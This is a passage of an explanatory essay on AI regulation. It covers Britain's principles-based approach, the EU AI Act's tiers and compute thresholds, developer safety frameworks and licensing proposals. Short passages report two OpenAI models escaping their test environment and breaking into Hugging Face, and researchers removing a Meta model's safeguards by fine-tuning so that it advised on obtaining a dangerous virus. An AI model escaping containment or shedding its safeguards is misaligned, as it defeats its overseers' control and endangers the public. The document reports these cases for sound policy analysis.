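The main statement of this model is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper in which the British government set out its plans. It has five principles, which build on the OECD's:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably throughout their lives, and someone should keep checking them for risks.
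- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk justifies.
- **Fairness:** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who is responsible at each stage.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to contest harmful decisions where appropriate.

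The government decided against creating an AI regulator or passing a law at first. It expected to require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed this was unnecessary. Even that duty would have applied to regulators rather than companies, and a regulator could have considered a principle and concluded that its sector needed no action. Some regulators had already warned that they lacked the legal basis to apply the principles. The government also created no new rights or routes to redress, so the fifth principle depended on existing routes.

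It rejected fixed tiers mainly because risk depends on how people use a system. Software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery is fairly harmless, even in critical infrastructure, and a clothing shop's chatbot does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps diagnose patients. This is a good argument against labelling whole sectors as high-risk, but a weaker one against the EU's AI Act, which lists particular uses within each area. In critical infrastructure the Act covers safety components, so the scratch detector would probably not count as high-risk under it either.

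The white paper's argument about missed benefits is harder for the EU to answer. British regulators told the government that a risk assessment should include the benefits lost by not using AI. A regulator following this advice would compare the hiring tool with the recruiters it replaces, a comparison the AI Act's tiers leave out.

The model also avoids some disputes over definitions. The UK's AI minister told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing legal responsibilities are the same whether a technology is AI or a simpler statistical method. The simple program that rejects everyone with a gap in employment falls outside the AI Act, but British equality law applies to it as well as to the hiring tool.

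### Where Britain still ranks by risk

Britain rejected fixed tiers but still ranks risks. The white paper directs regulators to focus on the risks AI poses in each context. Nearly all of these regulators must also follow a code that, in line with the Hampton Review, tells them to base their work on risk. As in the EU, data protection law requires extra steps for high-risk uses of personal data.

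William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, described the same practice at a parliamentary hearing in February 2026. He said the ICO has to cover the whole economy, so it has to put its resources where they will have the most impact (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).

The British approach differs from the EU's mainly in who ranks the uses of AI and when. EU legislators ranked them in advance and published the list, while each British regulator ranks the uses in its own field and can revise its ranking without new legislation. However, a British employer cannot look up which tier its software is in.

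### What has followed since 2023

In August 2023 a House of Commons committee recommended a short bill that would have done little more than write the principles into law. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the government replied that it would legislate only if existing measures proved inadequate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the sector-based approach in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation.

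The Labour government elected that July had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Evidence given to a UK Parliament committee in October 2025 quoted the government's description of the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", a scope that would have excluded the hiring tool. By December 2025, *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025), from the workplace research group IFOW, described the bill as "postponed indefinitely". Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed his own bill with duties on transparency, labelling and auditing, which he defends in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*. Bills from individual members rarely pass without government support.

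Pressure grew in autumn 2026. In its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused". It asked for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others, which would bring Britain much closer to the EU's approach. A government spokesperson conceded that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

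In its formal reply to the committee on 20 November, the government again stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that international principles should come before a national AI law. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on safeguards in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a bill still has no timetable. Parliament has also not created the "due regard" duty, more than three and a half years after the white paper.

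### The AI Growth Lab

Relying on existing law also has a drawback for companies, because a regulator can interpret a principle flexibly but usually cannot waive a statute that forbids a new product or was written for humans. The white paper gave the example of self-driving cars, because British road safety law worked by licensing drivers. Regulators could not solve that problem with guidance, and Parliament passed a separate law for self-driving cars in 2024.

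In October 2025 the government proposed a more general solution, the AI Growth Lab. Which?'s *DSIT consultation on proposed AI Growth Lab* explains that companies would test AI products on real customers under close supervision, and that regulators would relax particular rules for the trial where necessary. techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* lists planning, clinical care and robotics as the government's main examples of areas where regulation slows adoption. The government also asked how it could make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely than a full act.

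The Lab needs new legal powers to relax rules. When the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, launched an advisory version in 2026, she promised legislation for that autumn, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Launches Advisory AI Growth Lab With Legal Services Pilot*. The advisory Lab brings regulators together to explain how existing rules apply, beginning with legal services. Legal regulators oversee only six kinds of work, so software that writes wills can fall outside their control, a gap the white paper had already identified. Joint advice from regulators may help a company that wants to comply, but it can't bring such software under their control.

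### Japan and India

Japan and India have also avoided tiers, with even less compulsion than Britain.

| | Britain | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | White paper, March 2023 | AI Act, May 2025 | Governance guidelines, November 2025 |
| What is binding | Existing laws; the principles are not | Existing laws, and a duty on companies to cooperate with government AI measures | Existing laws; the guidelines are voluntary |
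| Who enforces | At least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI | Existing regulators; the government can investigate harms and advise companies | Existing ministries and regulators, such as the central bank |
| Penalty for ignoring the AI text itself | None | None | None |

Japan's AI law mostly sets out duties for the government. Gutiérrez lists its provisions on research, shared infrastructure, training and public education. When AI harms people's rights, the government can study the case and issue guidance. A company that ignored the guidance would face no fine under the AI law, though its conduct could still violate data protection or copyright law.

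India's guidelines contain seven principles, including "innovation over restraint". They conclude that the country does not need a separate AI law yet, because existing laws cover many of the risks and legislators can amend them where necessary. India's principle of fairness is nearly identical to Britain's, but its existing laws give an applicant rejected by the hiring tool much less protection. India has no general law against discrimination by private employers, only narrower ones on grounds such as sex and disability. In November 2025 the government also gave companies 18 months to prepare for most duties under its data protection law.

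### The hiring tool under British law

The white paper describes an imaginary company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists candidates from their application forms. The government expected the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the ICO and the inspectorate for employment agencies to issue joint guidance for such companies. If the retail chain and the software company were British, their position would be roughly as follows.

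| Body | Law | What it could do about the tool | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRC | Equality Act 2010 | Investigate discrimination and support an applicant's case | Little money |
| ICO | Data protection law | Audit how either company uses personal data, and order changes or impose fines | Covers only personal data |
| Agency inspectorate | Employment agency law | Inspect recruitment agencies | No power here, because the chain hires for itself |
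| Employment tribunal | Equality Act 2010 | Award compensation | The applicant has to bring a case |

The chain rejects 9,000 people without anyone reading their applications. A law passed in 2025 permits most such automated decisions if the chain tells applicants about them and offers safeguards like those in the GDPR, including human review on request. The ICO must write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which should make these safeguards more specific.

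It is harder to say whether the tool is fair. In the earlier example, it wrongly rejected 4 percent of group A and 12 percent of group B. If the groups differ by race or sex, this could be indirect discrimination, a practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. The Equality Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so the chain would learn whether its reason was good enough only if a case reached a tribunal. The 50 good candidates whose file format the tool misread would have no discrimination claim, because the Act does not protect people who use an unusual file format. They would have to rely on the data protection rule that personal data must be accurate.

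Nobody would have to approve the tool before the chain used it. At the February hearing, the EHRC and the ICO confirmed that they have no power to approve tools in advance, although organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in evidence to the UK Parliament that no regulator is responsible for recruitment as a whole and that few rules cover the development and sale of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights adds that software companies can pass liability on to their customers, who are often less able to prevent harm. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the software company will have to do most of the compliance work.

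### What regulators have achieved

The ICO tested part of this system in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), an audit of companies that develop and supply hiring software. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed gender or ethnicity from people's names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. This is good evidence that a regulator can improve hiring software without an AI law. But the companies had agreed to be audited, so the results may make the industry look better than it is. The worst practices had also continued for years under laws that already applied to them.

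Other regulators are less well placed. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the regulator's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35 percent cut. The EHRC had taken on more work in that time. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

The EHRC's work also shows how much an individual may depend on a regulator's help. The EHRC supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Stephenson said the software was worse at recognising black faces. The driver's only obvious route to redress was court, and he could not have afforded a case alone.

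Regulators' powers are also uneven. Stephenson considered health care well regulated and social security much less so. The tax authority had used an automated system to find parents who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63 percent of the cases it identified, the parents had not left permanently. Existing law has adapted to new kinds of AI only as far as its original scope allows. Ofcom could investigate the Grok chatbot's activity on the social network X under online safety law, but some other chatbots and image generators are at the edge of that law or outside it.

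Ministers can reply that specialist regulators still know their sectors better than a new AI regulator would. In finance, the Treasury maintains that existing rules make firms manage the risks of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). This argument is strongest in finance because its regulators have broad powers and have enforced general principles for more than 20 years.

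### The experience of financial regulation

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised Northern Rock, had 11 principles for firms alongside thousands of pages of detailed rules. One principle required firms to treat customers fairly. The most important test of that principle was the sale of payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Banks had sold it to many people who could never have claimed on it, such as the self-employed.

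In 2010 the FSA told firms to judge complaints about past sales against its principles as well as its detailed rules. The banks' trade association sued, arguing that the FSA could not use a broad principle to demand more than its specific rules did. The High Court rejected that argument in 2011, and firms eventually paid back about £38 billion. The principle covered conduct that the detailed rules had missed, which is the best argument for having such a principle. But the compensation came years after the sales, and the banks could complain that they had only learned afterwards what fairness required.

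By 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, had become more sceptical, remarking that principles do not work on people who have none. The later regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, kept using principles, but in 2023 it added a duty on firms to deliver good outcomes for customers, backed by detailed rules and guidance.

Britain's AI principles lack the legal force and oversight that made the financial ones effective. The FSA could fine a firm for breaching its principles even if the firm had broken no other rule. It also licensed every firm it supervised, so it knew whom to watch. No British regulator has a register of employers that use hiring software, and none can fine an employer for breaching the white paper's fairness principle. The record in finance therefore supports binding principles enforced by a strong regulator, but offers little support for voluntary ones.

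### Broad principles or detailed rules

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that broad standards cost less to write than detailed rules but more to apply, because each firm has to work out what a standard means. Writing a detailed rule is therefore worth the expense when many firms face the same situation.

If 5,000 British employers used similar screening tools and each paid a lawyer £2,000 to find out what fairness requires, they would spend £10 million in total. If regulators instead spent £1 million on detailed rules and each employer then needed only £500 of advice, the total would be £3.5 million. For an unusual tool with 20 users, advice on the broad principle would cost £40,000 in total, and writing special rules would waste money.

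By this reasoning, broad principles alone are poorly suited to hiring software, because so many employers use it in much the same way. The white paper's plan for joint guidance on recruitment implies as much. But cautious firms keep asking regulators exactly what they must do, so guidance can gradually become as detailed as the rules it was meant to replace, as Julia Black warned in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). Conversely, detailed laws can end up relying on vague standards. The AI Act requires remaining risks to be "acceptable", which is as vague as anything in the British white paper.

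## General-purpose models and harms whose probability is unknown, from 2022

Risk tiers are easiest to apply when officials know what an AI system is for. The hiring tool scores job applications, so its provider can look up that use in the AI Act's list. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no single use to look up. It can write children's stories, draft contracts, fix software or screen job applicants, depending on what people ask it to do.

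The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose models, as Kolt notes in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022. By then, EU governments were already drafting rules for general-purpose systems.

### Why intended use was not enough

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that a system is much easier to test when its task is known. Developers can check a hiring tool against past applications whose outcomes they know. Developers train a language model to predict missing words, and customers decide afterwards what to use it for. The developers can test general abilities such as reasoning, but the test questions often don't resemble the work people later give the model. Extra training or differently worded instructions can also change how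 the model behaves.

Some abilities of general-purpose models surprise their developers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce English text, but it could write computer code too. Faults can also spread widely because many products use the same model. Kolt compares this with a flaw in a popular software framework that led to the theft of 143 million people's financial records in 2017.

EU governments first tried to fit general-purpose AI systems into the existing risk tiers. Their November 2022 draft applied some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, but exempted any provider whose instructions excluded all such uses. Kolt objected that the companies best able to fix a fault could avoid these duties by adding a sentence to a manual.

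The final Act still puts duties on some customers. If the retail chain's recruiters used a general chatbot to score applications, the chain could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it gave the chatbot that purpose. It would then have to document and test a model it did not build. Legislators also added a separate chapter for the models themselves. The European Parliament's research service writes in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

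Wang and colleagues prefer regulating the uses of AI and their effects to regulating models. This works for hiring, which is on the high-risk list whatever software an employer uses. It works less well for harm outside any listed use, such as when someone asks a chatbot for help with an attack.

### The argument from uncertainty

Fry argues that when lawmakers place a system in a risk tier, they assume "by default" that its harms have a probability, though they rarely explain how they estimated it. Fry uses Julia Black's categories to class some harms from the most advanced models as "unknown unknowns", meaning harms nobody has thought of.

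Fry uses the example of ChaosGPT, a program that someone built on OpenAI's GPT-4 a month after the model's release in 2023 and instructed to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but achieved nothing. This is weak evidence of danger, but it shows how quickly people find uses that a model's developer never intended.

Kolt worries most about "algorithmic black swans". The essayist Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for rare events with enormous effects that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kaminski gives a reason to expect them from AI. In complex systems, many tiny events can coexist with a few very large ones. Kaminski uses the physicist Albert-László Barabási's image of a planet where most creatures are very short but nobody would be surprised to meet one 100 feet tall. A visitor who measured the first 1,000 creatures would learn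 little about the height of the tallest. Similarly, a long record of small AI failures may be little help in predicting how bad the largest could be.

Suppose a regulator must decide which of two systems belongs in the higher tier. System A has a 10 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, so its expected harm is 10 units. System B could cause 100,000 units, but expert estimates of the probability range from one in a million to one in a hundred.

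| Probability that B causes the harm | B's expected harm | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | A |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | A |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Neither |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | B |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | B |

The ranking of A and B reverses at a probability of one in 10,000, well inside the experts' range. Taking a midpoint of that range doesn't settle the ranking, because there is more than one way to calculate it. The midpoint in the table's middle row gives a tie, but the ordinary average of the two extremes is about one in 200, which makes B's expected harm 500 units, far above A's.

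Experience may not settle the matter either. Even if B's true yearly probability were one in a hundred, there would be a 90 percent chance of ten years without a disaster. The regulator would need about 30,000 disaster-free years to be 95 percent confident that the yearly probability was below one in 10,000.

The argument covers only harms whose probability is unknown. Testers can measure how often a general-purpose model wrongly rejects job applicants, just as they can for any other hiring tool. The Australian government accepted part of the argument in 2024, when it was still planning its guardrails. According to Fry, the government acknowledged that a risk-based law might miss unpredictable dangers from the most advanced models, but favoured such a law anyway.

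### Training compute as a substitute for risk

Legislators who could not rank models by use or expected harm looked for something they could measure. The AI Act has a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" of this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ (10 trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

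A common way to estimate the number of operations used to train a model is to multiply its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of pieces of text in its training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the same figure.

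A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. It can argue at the same time that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), providers in the class must evaluate their models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

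The threshold measures the amount of computation used to build a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends such thresholds as objective and usable before anyone knows what a model can do. Compute is also a reasonable guide to general ability, since models built with more of it tend to score better on tests. But *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities and systemic risk separately, so a model can be very capable without posing a systemic risk.

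A model can also be dangerous without much compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biology model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. Kolt cites an experiment in which a drug-discovery program, running on a company's own server, took less than six hours to design the nerve agent VX and many other chemical weapons. Designing a poison is easier than making it, but the experiment shows that a model's danger may have little to do with its size.

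The threshold also applies to a growing number of ordinary models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving, but the threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵, is still above it years after other models surpassed GPT-4's capabilities. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models over the threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out. The largest with a compute estimate, xAI's Grok-3, had used 46 times the threshold.

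*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit did not grow and all those models were on sale in the EU, there would be about three to nine models per staff member.

The threshold leaves out some of what makes recent models capable. Many now give better answers if they compute for longer before replying, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, imposed any duty based on this extra computing. Two companies could run the same model, one allowing a second per answer and the other an hour, and the threshold would treat them alike.

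Regulators also have to trust the compute figures that companies report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no government has an independent technical way to check them. Developers might also avoid a threshold by splitting up the training or by training a small model on a larger one's output. Outsiders can only estimate compute, and when Epoch AI inferred it from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model it put at 1.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations could easily have used 0.7 × 10²⁵, which is under the 10²⁵ threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁵.

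There is little agreement on where a threshold should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the proposals would prohibit training above a specified number of operations, and these limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a factor of 1,000.

The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and it can add a smaller model such as ESM3 to the class individually. These powers make the rule more flexible, but to use them well, officials must find another way to judge how dangerous a model is, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

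### The Code of Practice and developers' own thresholds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Code does not give signatories the presumption of compliance that a standard would.

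The Code's safety chapter brings back risk tiers but lets the companies that sign it define them. These tiers are measurable, based mainly on what a model can do, and cover four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The companies also decide which risks are acceptable and explain their reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

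Much of the rest concerns how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four jobs that providers must assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving assurance that it works. An official can check whether these sensible arrangements exist, but a company could assign all four jobs and still accept too much risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms, so the official has no numerical limit to compare with the company's.

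The tiers resemble those that developers had already written for themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the best-known examples: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and requires stronger security and stricter release controls once a model has them.

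A capability threshold is more closely tied to the harm than a compute threshold, since it covers models that can design weapons, even small ones, and excludes large models that can't. But it depends on good tests, and developers can only test for dangers they have thought of. The results can also be unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with such weapons, though it had not established that it had. This was a cautious way to handle doubt, but Anthropic was free to choose another. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

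Capability also does not establish the probability of harm, since a model that can help with an attack may never do so if few people want that help and safeguards stop those who do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* objects that developers say little in their frameworks about who may use a dangerous capability, and that a capability threshold alone does not keep a model under control.

Events in 2026 supported the second objection. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). A threshold that only controls release cannot prevent damage during testing. The AI Act may have the same weakness. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026) argues that the Act's duties begin when a provider puts a model on the market, so it is unclear whether they cover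 a model still in internal testing.

### Ranking by severity alone

Defenders of tiers can reply that a regulator can put B in a higher tier without knowing its probability, because B's worst case is 1,000 times worse than A's. Gasiola and colleagues found that the AI Act already mostly ranks uses by severity. The Act's definition of systemic risk also doesn't require a probability and is based on a model's reach and its possible effects on health, safety, rights or society.

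Kolt's article offers some theoretical support in its discussion of the "maximin" rule, under which a regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The law professor Cass Sunstein considers the rule a poor guide to most public policy because it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome may be. But he thinks it useful when nobody can assign probabilities, as with some pandemics and new technologies. B fits that description better than A.

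The reply works for B but needs a minimum probability. If severity alone set the tier, a System C that could also cause 100,000 units of harm, but with a probability of one in a trillion, would be in the same tier as B. People can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any general-purpose model, so without a minimum nearly all of them would end up in the top tier. The Act's definition sets a rough minimum by referring to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. A regulator can apply it without knowing where B falls in the experts' range, since even one in a million is far more likely than one in a trillion.

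Ranking by severity fails for unknown unknowns, because nobody can rate a harm that nobody has imagined. It also doesn't determine how precautionary the top tier should be, such as whether to forbid a system until its developer proves it safe. Kolt warns that heavy restrictions could hold back useful AI, including tools that would make AI safer.

### Whether testing can supply the missing numbers

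The other reply is that regulators can base tiers on poor estimates at first and improve them later, because companies in the higher tiers have to test their models and disclose the results. This works well for failures that testers can try to trigger many times. For example, a laboratory can ask a chatbot for help with a nerve agent 30,000 times. If the chatbot never helps, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it would help with fewer than one in 10,000 such requests, provided that real requests resemble the tests.

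If a chatbot fails once in 1,000 requests, someone who tries 3,000 times has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The probability of a disaster also depends on how many people try and whether they could make the weapon, which laboratory tests cannot measure. Testing would narrow the range for System B, perhaps enough to settle its rank, but could not produce an exact figure.

The EU has only recently begun to collect such information. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers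 from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. A Commission spokesman said in September that the AI Office could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why officials need their own sources. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let the training continue. The incident happened before the AI Office had its new powers, so it is not a fair test of them. Officials are also still working out how to test models themselves. In the European Commission's November 2026 *Call for participants*, the AI Office asked experts for advice on evaluating systemic-risk models.

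Kolt suggests a way to estimate how many faults the testers miss. Regulators would pay outsiders to look for faults in AI systems, and would secretly plant some themselves. Suppose they planted 20, and the searchers found 15 of these along with 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the searchers found three-quarters of the real faults, so there are about 40 real faults and about 10 are still undiscovered. But regulators can only plant kinds of faults they already know about, so the method would probably underestimate the number of faults that nobody has imagined.

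## Precautionary regulation: bans, licences and proof of safety

The precautionary principle allows a government to restrict something before anyone has proved that it does harm. The weak form means only that uncertainty does not justify inaction, while the strong form bans a product until someone has shown that it is safe. Several scholars and politicians want to apply the strong form to the most dangerous AI, mostly through licences like those for new medicines.

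### Weak and strong precaution

Both forms appear in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which gives guidelines for acting on incomplete science. The Commission cites the 1992 Earth Summit's Rio Declaration, under which governments that face serious or irreversible damage should not delay cost-effective measures because the science is uncertain. This is weak precaution, which permits action but does not require it, and the Commission accepted that the right response may be to fund research or do nothing. If a few early tests suggested that the hiring tool marked down disabled applicants, an authority could order more tests without first proving discrimination.

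Strong precaution reverses the burden of proof. A country that requires approval before sale presumes that a product is dangerous until the company provides scientific evidence that it is not. EU law treats medicines, pesticides and food additives this way, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, but for most other products consumers have to demonstrate the danger. The European Commission was willing to shift the burden to producers in particular cases but not as a general rule.

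The guidelines also state that precautionary measures should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and change as the evidence improves. Officials must first identify a possible danger and evaluate the evidence as fully as they can, so the guidelines offer little help with harms that nobody has thought of. But officials don't need to estimate a probability, and the Commission points to a World Trade Organization ruling on growth hormones, which confirmed that a risk assessment may include evidence that can't be quantified.

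Majone (2002) calls the precautionary approach "deeply ambiguous" and warns that governments can use it to disguise protectionism, a danger the Commission itself acknowledged. The complaint about ambiguity is fair, because the guidelines describe the acceptable level of risk as a political judgement and do not suggest how to set it.

### The bans in the AI Act

The AI Act is a risk-based law, but its bans are precautionary. For example, it bans companies from selling emotion recognition software to employers, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban applies even if a company can prove that its product works well, and authorities don't have to show that the software hurt anyone. Legislators acted partly on scientific doubt, since the Act's recitals mention serious concerns about whether software can infer emotions reliably.

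Such a ban is stricter than a licence, because a company can earn a licence with good evidence but only legislators can lift a ban. The Commission must consider each year whether the list of bans needs changing, which fits its own condition that precautionary measures stay open to review. Some bans, such as those on "nudification" tools, are not precautionary in this sense, because the harm was already widespread.

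The high-risk tier also resembles strong precaution, because the provider has to produce evidence before selling. But the company behind the hiring tool judges that evidence itself and can start selling without anyone's approval. If it misjudges the risk, the sale goes ahead unless an inspector notices.

### When release pays

Suppose releasing an AI model brings a benefit *B* if the model is safe and a loss *L* if it is harmful, and not releasing it brings neither. If the probability of harm is *p*, the expected value of release is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. This is positive only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

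If release brings either a benefit of 1 or a loss of 99, its expected value is positive only when the probability of the loss is below a limit of 1 percent. At a probability of 0.5 percent, the expected value is 0.995 − 0.495, or 0.5. At 2 percent, it is 0.98 − 1.98, or −1. A loss of 9 would raise the limit to 10 percent, and a loss of 999,999 would lower it to one in a million.

An economist doing an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would accept this rule, so it isn't specifically precautionary. Precaution determines who must supply the estimate of *p*, and what happens if nobody can. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and expert estimates range from 0.1 to 5 percent. Neither the government nor the company can show which side of the limit the probability is on, so the company can release the model if the burden of proof is on the government, but not if the burden is on the company. The American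 ban on asbestos products collapsed in 1991 because the burden was on the government.

A company's own calculation may also differ from society's. If it received the whole benefit of 1 but paid for only 9 of the 99 units of loss, it would expect to gain from release whenever the probability of the loss was below 10 percent. At 5 percent, the company would expect to gain 0.5, while society would expect to lose 4.

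Safety becomes harder to prove as the possible loss grows. If testers could trigger the harm in a laboratory, they would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and about 3 million to be as confident that it is below one in a million. For the worst harms, which nobody can safely trigger, a duty to prove safety by testing would amount to a ban.

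### Proposals for licences

The best-known licensing proposal is Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), named after the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Tutt argues that criminal law and lawsuits cannot cope with complex algorithms and that a similar federal agency should approve certain kinds before sale.

The agency would have the power to sort algorithms into categories by design, complexity and potential for harm, keep the dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, and restrict how people used them afterwards. Tutt sketches a scale from programs that only follow fixed instructions to ones that can improve themselves. The proposal therefore combines risk tiers with strong precaution at the top.

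Tutt's agency would judge an algorithm by its intended use, which would work for the hiring tool but not for a general-purpose model.

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale make the broader proposal that anyone who wants to use high-risk AI should first have to justify that use. They think regulators have relied too much on dealing with harm afterwards. They regard the AI Act as a first attempt at such a system but want it to cover more uses and to make the justification more open to the public.

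One of their requirements is that the system be appropriate for its purpose. The software company would have to show that the hiring tool was accurate and did not discriminate, and that scoring people this way was a legitimate basis for rejecting them. This requirement addresses Kaminski's complaint that risk regulation takes the use of a technology for granted. It would also give the licensing agency much more discretion, because error rates cannot show whether a use is legitimate.

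Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, want governments to regulate both the uses of AI and the technology itself, starting with research and development. They point out that AI models are opaque and have surprising abilities, that anyone can copy a model cheaply, and that models increasingly act on their own. Since the benefits and dangers are both uncertain, Arbel and colleagues conclude that governments should err on the side of caution.

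Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment on one of Meta's language models, which had cost about $5 million to train. When researchers asked it how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus to release it, the model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on extra training that removed its safeguards, and the altered model gave them advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But the experiment shows a problem for any licensing system, because an agency could approve a safe model and someone else could make it unsafe a week later. If people can download a model, the agency would have to test what the model can do without its safeguards.

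### Calls to pause or prohibit

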